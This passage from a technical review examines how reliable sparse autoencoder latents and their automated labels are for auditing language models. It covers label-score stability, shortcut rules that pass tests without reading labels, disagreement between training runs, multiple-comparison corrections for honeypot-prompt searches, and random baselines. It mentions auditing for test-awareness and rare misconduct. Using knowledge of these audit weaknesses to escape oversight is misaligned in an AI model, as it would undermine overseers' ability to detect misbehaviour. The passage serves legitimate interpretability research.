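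In the smaller SAEs, this filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Leaving it out would understate the sensitivity of latents that need more context than a short excerpt provides, but using it selects latents that are easy to activate. An auditor who picks a latent from the full dictionary can't assume that it is easy to activate.

High sensitivity also doesn't show that a label is right. The "Hello Tom" latent could have 100% sensitivity even though its label is too broad, because a careful writer would include "Hello" in every new text. An auditor needs to test the latent against its own examples and the label against texts that nearly fit it.

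### One label for many latents

A label can describe a latent accurately without distinguishing it from others. McCann analysed 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand, taken from SAEs for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents.

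McCann calls this *descriptive collision* and measures it by how much information a label gives about which latent it belongs to. Picking out one of $N$ latents takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ latents share the label $a$, a person who knows the label still needs another $\log_2 n_a$ bits, so on average the label provides

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a .$$

For the 722 latents, this is 6.65 of the 9.5 bits needed to identify one. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to choosing between about seven equally likely latents. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the missing bits.

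These figures probably exaggerate the problem for someone auditing one layer of one model. The collection covers two models and many layers, and more than half of the reused labels appear in more than one layer. Many labels also concern grammatical number, so the latents are more alike than a random sample would be. However, people wrote these labels with care, and McCann expects language models to reuse labels at least as often. The exact figures are slightly uncertain because the subtotals for the two models add up to 747 and McCann mentions only one duplicate.

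The usual tests can't detect collision, where two latents that behave differently have the same label. If both fire on the same test texts, they get the same score. McCann proposes a test that compares a latent with the latents that fire on the most similar texts. The second model reads the label and two texts, one that activates only the first latent and one that activates only its neighbour, and picks the text that fits the label better. If the label were only "the name Tom", the model would have to guess between "Hello Tom" and "Dear Tom". In the suggested setting, this test takes about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary detection score, and McCann hasn't tried it.

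When several latents have similar labels, it is easy to examine the wrong one. This doesn't make a presence claim false, because a label can be true of every latent that has it. But before reporting that "the test-awareness latent" never fired, an auditor should check how many latents have labels like that.

### Scores that change when the test is repeated

A latent's label score should stay about the same when someone repeats the test with other examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the label, or the wording of the label. The model that scores the labels stayed the same.

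They measured stability with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score across conditions. An ICC near 1 means that each latent keeps its score. An ICC near 0 means that a latent's score in one run is useless for predicting its score in the next. Below 0.5 usually counts as poor.

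| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

(The first figure in each pair is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.)

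Detection and simulation scores were fairly stable when only the wording changed, so they do depend on a label's meaning. But they were very unstable when the examples changed. The ten highest-scoring latents from one draw of examples overlapped with the ten from another little or no more than expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were unreliable in both cases.

Together, these four choices caused more variation in the scores than the SAE's design did, for every metric and both models. For the simulation metric on Pythia-160M, the sampling of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

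Chanin found that an SAE's average autointerp score varied by only about 0.5% when the evaluation seed changed, and van der Ben and colleagues also found fairly stable averages. Stable averages are compatible with noisy scores for individual latents, because random errors largely cancel when many scores are averaged. However, an audit usually depends on a few specific latents, and averaging across the dictionary doesn't make their scores more reliable.

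Some of the instability may have ordinary causes. A latent for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia than on computer code, but this can't explain the disagreement between two collections of general web text. A low ICC can also occur when the latents differ little in quality, because small errors then change their ranking. Each collection contained only about 320,000 tokens, so many latents would have had few examples. The study covers one layer of each model and uses one scoring model.

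van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring each latent with several draws and reporting the ICC. Checking whether different runs produce similar labels isn't a substitute, because the labels remained similar even when their scores varied a lot.

### High scores without reading the label

A test of labels should be impossible to pass without reading them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some standard tests don't meet this requirement. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, stores fuzzing tests for an SAE on the small model GPT-2. The activating excerpts in these tests are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. A rule could therefore answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label or the text.

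On 1,001 stored tests covering 500 random latents, this rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on firing excerpts and on non-firing excerpts) of 0.979. The language models given the labels reached only 0.838. Another rule, which only counted the marked tokens, reached 0.969, because the non-firing excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and the firing ones had 1.9.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code. If the marks on non-firing excerpts were in random positions instead, the first rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions, so the evidence for it is stronger.

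The language models could have used the counting shortcut, but Chen considers it unsettled whether they did. The models mostly answered correctly when the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per model. However, their accuracy tended to be higher on latents where the counting rule did well.

Chen also tested 49 latents on excerpts cut at random positions, which removes the clue given by the centre token. A commercial model called Jev predicted the activations from the labels with an average correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.478 on the stored excerpts. The new excerpts were also longer and contained a different mix of texts, so the clue may not explain the whole drop. Shuffling the labels between latents lowered the correlation to 0.013, so the real labels did contain information about what the latents respond to. The latents ranked similarly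 on the new and stored excerpts, so the clue inflates scores but may not much change which labels look best.

A label's score is hard to interpret on its own. An auditor should also report the score of the best rule that ignores the label, tested on the same texts, and the same model's score with shuffled labels.

### Whether the label or the latent is at fault

A low label score could mean that the language model described the latent badly, or that the latent has no clear meaning. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to help people tell these two cases apart. Three experts each used it to sort all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9b. They could see 20 activating examples per latent, labels from three different language models, and three scores for each label. Each expert judged between 138 and 168 latents or pairs of latents by hand in about two hours, and a classifier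 extended the judgments to the rest.

| Diagnosis | Share of latents, by expert |
|---|---|
| The labels describe the latent well | 45% to 51% |
| The latent fires on examples with no common pattern | 43% to 46% |
| The labels miss a pattern in spelling, form or context | 5% to 9% |
| Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

All three experts attributed most failures to the SAE rather than to the models that wrote the labels. If they are right, better labelling would help with only a small share of the failures.

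The last category shows why checking labels one at a time can be misleading. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and another fired on "state". The second latent's label, which mentioned "state", was accurate. Only someone who compared the two latents would notice that the first did not fire on "state", which looks like absorption.

The percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with a reference set of 233 latents that one of them had judged with help from a language model. Across the five categories, the experts' combined answers had an average F1 of 0.62, and the classifiers' answers alone averaged between 0.23 and 0.29. The experts mainly disagreed about how strict to be when deciding whether a latent was well described or had no pattern. The tool's default score threshold was also set so that roughly half of latents would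 count as well described, which may have influenced the result of about half.

Label scores alone were worse than experts at finding bad latents. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, the thresholds misclassified 58% of the latents with no common pattern as well described. A filter based on such scores, like the one in the AI-text detector, could accept many latents that a person would reject.

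### Interpretability depends on the criterion

Paulo and Belrose test latents without using labels. In their *intruder test*, a person or a language model is given five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and were right 65% of the time. The latents that were easy for them were mostly also easy for Claude Sonnet 3.5 (a rank correlation of 0.85), so a model can be used to test many more latents than people could.

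The test also shows that a latent's meaning can depend on how strongly it fires. The researchers' accuracy was 78% on the strongest activations but lower on weak ones. In another version, all five texts activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. A language model found the odd one 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest. If strong and weak firings had the same meaning, it should have found the odd one about 20% of the time. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore not fit the weak firings.

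The intruder test doesn't solve the problem of easy test texts. The odd text is chosen at random from texts that activate other latents, so someone could pass the test on the "Hello Tom" latent by picking the text without "Tom".

The share of the 56 latents that counts as "interpretable" also depends heavily on the cutoff score. It is 33% if latents must score above 80%, and 86% if they need to score at least 30%.

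A label can correctly describe a neuron's main job and still be wrong for some of its activations. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata gave a preliminary, disputed estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.) The estimate isn't about SAE latents, and "one main job" is a lenient criterion. If 80% of a neuron's strong positive activations involve legal language and the other 20% involve unrelated topics, its positive pole has one main job, but an auditor who took every strong positive activation as a sign of legal language would be wrong one time in five.

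## Agreement between separately trained dictionaries

A label describes a latent from one training run. Training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order can still learn different dictionaries. Another run may therefore not produce the latent that an audit relies on.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers therefore compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. The simplest method pairs each latent in the first dictionary with its most similar latent in the second, so several latents can have the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs them one to one, as GT-MCC does. If the first dictionary had two nearly identical latents for San Francisco and the second had one, the simple method would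 match both to it, while the Hungarian algorithm would leave one of them with an unrelated partner.

The choice between the two matching methods makes little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got almost the same results with both. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%.

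The threshold for calling two latents "the same" matters much more. Most researchers require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, far above the roughly 0.15 that a random direction would reach on SynthSAEBench. But this threshold allows matching latents to be up to 46 degrees apart, so two latents that both match a third can be at right angles to each other.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if both runs choose the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this rule with several thresholds to BatchTopK SAEs, comparing SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million:

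| Requirement | Pythia-160M | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | 69% | 85% |
| Same partner, both cosines at least 0.3 | 62% | 73% |
| Same partner, both cosines at least 0.5 | 38% | 49% |
| Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 15% | 18% |

The share of Qwen latents that have a counterpart can be correctly reported as 85% or as 18%, depending on the rule for what counts as a counterpart, so an agreement figure means little unless the rule is reported with it.

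### How much two runs share

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. By their matching rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Agreement fell when the dictionary was wider or when more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

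They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Latents that fired often were more likely to appear in every run, although some frequent ones appeared in only one run.

Latents without a match can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a detection test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.10. A single run can therefore miss a recognisable concept that another run finds.

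Suppose each training run has a 30% chance of producing a latent for some concept. One dictionary would lack it 70% of the time, but nine independent dictionaries would all lack it only about 4% of the time. An auditor who wants to claim that a concept is absent from a model should therefore search several dictionaries. For a very rare concept, the chance per run may be close to zero, and extra runs would hardly help.

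Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the disagreement between separately trained SAEs to the many local optima in the training loss where training can stop.

### Stable and unstable latents

The share of latents that two runs have in common doesn't tell an auditor whether a particular latent would come back. To estimate this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They took one SAE as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with each reference latent:

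$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for latent } i}{95} .$$

The average was about 0.75. A latent counted as stable if $\hat{p}_i$ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05, which made 52% of latents stable and 10% unstable. The average is much higher than 42% or 30% partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder, so a latent can count as reappearing even if it fires on different tokens in the new run.

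Few auditors could train 95 extra SAEs. If a latent reappears in each of four extra runs, its true probability of reappearing could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Reappearing in ten out of ten runs would raise this lower bound to 74%.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much stable and unstable latents matter. They switched off randomly chosen stable latents, or four times as many unstable ones, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable latents did much more harm on both measures. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), but this can't be the whole explanation, because four of them together fire more often than one stable latent.

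Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of labels. Among latents with reasonably good labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to reflexive pronouns. In a test on 100 labels, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups from the labels alone with 88% accuracy.

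This is reassuring for an auditor interested in common, meaningful concepts, but less so for one looking for rare misconduct. A latent for a rare behaviour could be unstable and still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires, while barely affecting an average over ordinary text.

Stability also depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
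|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels at once. The L1 design was the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but it reconstructed the activations least accurately. It also did badly on every measure on SynthSAEBench's artificial data, so its stability does not guarantee quality.

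### Reproducible subspaces

When a latent fails to reappear, the new SAE may have lost the information or may represent it with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second is common. Unstable latents from separate runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, even though their individual directions differ. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for its own.

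A toy model shows how SAEs with different random starts can learn different latents from the same data. Of its 100 true features in 32 dimensions, eighty pointed in general directions and the other twenty all lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly each time, but the latents for the other twenty reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so many different sets of latents can represent those twenty features equally well. The random start can determine which set an SAE learns.

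The results from Gerasimov and colleagues partly answer the objection that SAEs find different features each time they are trained. Much of the difference between runs may be in how they divide a region that every run finds, and the latents that contribute most are mostly the same across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

Agreement on a subspace is not enough for an audit, however, because an auditor reports that a particular labelled latent was active, and nobody has a comparable way to label a subspace. The shared subspace is also large. By a measure of effective dimensionality, unstable latents used 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. An auditor who knows only that a latent lies in this subspace knows very little about its meaning. A subspace claim would be more useful for a small, well-understood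 group, such as the ring of month names in Mistral-7B.

### When there is only one right dictionary

There are mathematical conditions under which two perfectly trained SAEs would have to agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rely on the *spark condition*. Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the latents' directions, and let $f$ and $f'$ be lists of latent strengths with at most $k$ nonzero entries each. The condition is that

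$$A f = A f' \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f' ,$$

so no activation can be built from two different combinations of up to $k$ latents. If two dictionaries both satisfy this condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly with $k$ latents each, a theorem guarantees that they are the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents.

An SAE satisfies the spark condition if its encoder recovers the correct strengths from any activation that its decoder can build. If two sets of strengths $f$ and $f'$ produce the same activation, so that $Af = Af'$, the encoder recovers the same strengths for both, so $f$ and $f'$ must be equal. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes SAEs towards this property.

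Real SAEs fall far short of these requirements. They don't reconstruct activations exactly, and their encoders often get feature strengths wrong. The toy model's twenty features also violate the spark condition because they lie in a plane, where any three directions can be combined in more than one way to give the same result. Month names would have the same problem, since their twelve directions span only a few dimensions.

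The theorem also assumes a great deal of data. The varied set contains $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples for a dictionary with $m$ latents, which for 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ is about $10^{363}$. That many examples guarantee uniqueness, but fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues' smallest test, with 16 features and $k = 3$, would need about 940,000 examples by this formula. They used 50,000, and TopK SAEs still recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, but it doesn't predict how much agreement an auditor should expect from a language model's SAE.

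### The case for requiring consistency

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report consistency between runs. If features change from run to run, other teams can't replicate findings about them, and someone has to label every new dictionary from scratch. Consistency matters even more when a developer trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary and labels, because outsiders can't check the data. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it by changing particular features also assume that those features are well defined.

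Song and colleagues argue that separately trained SAEs can learn consistent features, against the objection that consistency is unattainable and researchers should accept SAE features as merely useful. They report that TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average score of 0.80, calculated like GT-MCC but with a second SAE in place of the true features. They agree with others that exploratory work doesn't need stable features, but argue that claims about causes or safety do. They also reject the suggestion that researchers should concentrate on larger circuits instead, since an account of a circuit is hard to verify if its parts change between runs.

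There are strong reasons to measure consistency, but the score of 0.80 doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, because it is an average rather than a share of matched latents. It also comes from the settings that gave the highest consistency in a search. About 8% of the matched pairs had a cosine below 0.34, and a language model rated the labels in those pairs as mostly unrelated. The average cosine fell from 0.96 for the most frequently active latents to 0.51 for the rarest, which is also where coverage is weakest.

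Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1-trained ones, the opposite of what the other two studies found. Their L1-trained SAEs had many latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered their average consistency. Differences in training and in the measure could therefore explain the conflict, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Attempts to raise agreement

A simple proposal is to penalise large weights during training. Jedryszek and Crook added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for the very small model Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). The share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

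However, the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. The trade could be worthwhile for presence claims, but it is probably harmful for absence claims, because the dictionary no longer covers a concept whose latent has died.

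Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this loss by pooling the latents from several SAE training runs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappear most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its sparse-probing score rose slightly (from 0.656 to 0.673), as did its autointerp score, while its SCR and TPP scores fell slightly. Some latents became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

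ConSDL, the method in *Beyond SAEs*, replaces the trained encoder with a separate calculation of latent strengths for each activation. In tests on two image models and two small language models, the average cosine between matched latents from different runs was 0.84, which is 18% higher than the average for six SAE designs but only 2% higher than the best design on that measure. The correlation between their strengths, which is more relevant to an auditor who reads firings, was 0.78. This is 36% higher than the SAE average and 13% higher than the best design on that measure, so the improvement is mainly in the firings. ConSDL's developers haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

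The ConSDL experiments also show that duplicate latents can make a dictionary appear more consistent than it is. One version of ConSDL had a cosine score of 0.85 on the image model CLIP, but 5,564 of its roughly 12,000 latents were near-copies of others. A version with a penalty on similar latents scored 0.78 and had only one duplicate. Copies of an easily found direction raise the average without adding information, so papers should report the number of duplicates alongside a consistency score.

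### More training data

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues reported how agreement changes with the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a similar SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed the strict rule rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. For L1-trained ReLU SAEs it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%.

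Reconstruction improved much sooner than agreement did. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens preserved the model's next-token predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million. Their scores differed by an average of 0.007 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An SAE can therefore perform almost as well as another by this measure while sharing only one latent in fifty with it.

These figures may overstate how well SAEs with different random initializations would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (e.g. latent 2782 matches latent 2782), which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started with the same weights. Gemma Scope raises the same concern. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every SAE in the collection used the same random seed, so similarities between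 them could partly come from that shared seed.

More training data doesn't seem to remove the disagreement completely. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. This fits a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues, which guarantees agreement with enough data only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. If several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, more activations of the same kind can't show which is right.

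### Reproducible errors

Two dictionaries can agree and both be wrong. In the earlier example of "dog" and "poodle", training favours absorption in every run. Two SAEs with complete absorption would match with cosines of 1.0, even though the "poodle" latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true feature and the "dog" latent does not activate on poodles. Hedging can also produce the same mixed latent in every run.

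A latent can also match a true feature without being reproducible across training runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data that had 80 features. The latents matched true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched latents from other runs with an average of only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs could represent the same features in different ways.

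*Beyond SAEs* reports that agreement between runs was closely related to correctness in its artificial tests, with a correlation of 0.90 for the recovery of true directions and 0.99 for the recovery of true strengths. But the features in those tests occurred independently, so the tests could not produce the shared errors that come from parent and child features. The relation could be much weaker in a language model, where features often occur together.

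Retraining an SAE with a new seed can reveal latents that depend on the random initialization, but not errors caused by the training loss or the data. For example, ten SAEs could all learn the same combined latent for "test" and "artificial text" if the two always appear together in their training data.

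## Comparison with chance

A latent that reappears in every training run can still match the behaviour under study by chance, because auditors usually find such latents by searching a whole dictionary. Suppose an auditor compares how strongly each of 32,768 latents fires on honeypot prompts and on ordinary prompts, and keeps every latent with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time if the latent were unrelated to prompt type. If none of the latents is related to prompt type, about 1,638 will still pass.

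Even if 100 latents really respond to honeypots and the test detects 80 of them, the other 32,668 would still produce about 1,633 false positives. False positives would then make up about 95% of the list.

### Correcting for the size of the search

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015, which keeps the probability of any false hits at or below 5%. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. In an ordinary two-sided test, a difference must be about 4.8 standard errors from zero instead of 2, so an effect of a given size needs roughly six times as many prompts to reach the threshold.

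Someone looking for leads can tolerate a few false ones. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all findings:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where $R$ is the number of latents reported and $V$ is the number of those that are false. The usual way to keep it below a level $q$ is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $qk/m$, then reports those $k$ latents. If 100 latents pass at $q = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.0003, which is 200 times as lenient as Bonferroni's. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, and latents that split or absorb one another may not be.

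An auditor can also divide the prompts in half, use one half to pick the ten most promising latents, and test only those ten on the other. With the Bonferroni correction, the p-value threshold for each latent is then 0.005.

None of these methods helps if the two sets of prompts differ in some irrelevant way. If the honeypot prompts are longer, for example, a latent for long texts really is associated with them and will survive any correction. The methods also treat the SAE and the model as fixed, so they can't show whether training the SAE contributed anything. Testing that requires a comparison with an SAE that has random parts, as Klotz and colleagues did when they subtracted an untrained SAE's score.

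### SAEs with random parts

The most extensive comparison of this kind is *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026. It used artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and SAEs whose number of latents and L0 matched the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

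When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings in data with this spread of frequencies, which makes the high explained variance less surprising.

The test is hard because, with 32 random directions per dimension, a typical feature has a cosine of about a third with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 on SynthSAEBench. But TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the task was possible in that case. The other designs may have failed partly because of how the researchers trained them, since their Matryoshka SAE also recovered directions worst on SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best.

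The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B, along with three versions in which they restricted what training could change:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Only the firing rules are trained.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, and training may move them only as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
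- The *frozen encoder* has random firing rules, apart from their thresholds. Its decoder directions are trained.

The table shows averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
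| Probing, 5 latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The study's abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, as the probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one.

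"Match" is also too strong for the study as a whole. The study made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a restricted one, across all layers, models and designs. The trained SAE was significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of them and at causal editing in 20. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30. The remaining comparisons don't show equality either, because there were only three seeds. For example, the probing gap between 0.72 and 0.69 would have needed to be about 0.04 to be significant.

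Some of the ties in causal editing provide almost no information about the SAEs. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. On that model, and on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b, every SAE scored close to 0.5.

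### What a tie shows

If a trained SAE and a partly random one get the same score, the score can't be evidence that training found the right features, because such evidence would have to be more likely when training has found them than when it hasn't. The trained SAE may still have found them, since the test might be so easy that both SAEs pass.

Which part was random also matters. Chanin's test with a shuffled decoder showed that label scores depend only on when a latent fires, and training could still freely change the firing rules in the two versions with restricted decoders. Soft-frozen latents would therefore be expected to score about as well as trained ones, and their average label scores were 0.88 and 0.90 respectively.

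The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for an auditor who reads firings, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents having label scores above 0.7. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) similarly reported that learned latents consistently had higher label scores than simpler baselines, especially in early layers. So label scores can distinguish random firing rules from learned ones on average. But 30% of a dictionary this size is about 22,000 latents, so an auditor who searches all of it can find many labels that score above 0.7 but are attached to random firing rules.

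The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that start:

$$w = 0.8\,w_{\text{start}} + 0.6\,f .$$

The researchers calculate that a random starting direction will almost never have a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent may not need to be that close to be useful. Their stricter versions partly answer this objection. With a required cosine of 0.95, a latent could reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature, yet the score for single-latent probing fell just from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

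The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggested in its abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised abstract, in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the narrower claim that current metrics can't be used to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The experiments on real models support the narrower claim better than the original one. The researchers recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each metric separately.

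### SAEs trained on random transformers

A random SAE tests what SAE training contributes. Researchers can test what the language model's own training contributes by randomising the model and training an ordinary SAE on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

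They made three random versions of each model. The first had the model's random weights from before training. For the second, they replaced every weight with a random number, matching the average and spread of the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it occurred.

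A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and a fuzzing test scored the labels. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text and got similar results.

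A random network can have readable latents because it still receives real text. If an input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, and an SAE may be able to find it. This equation leaves out a transformer's nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect explains their results.

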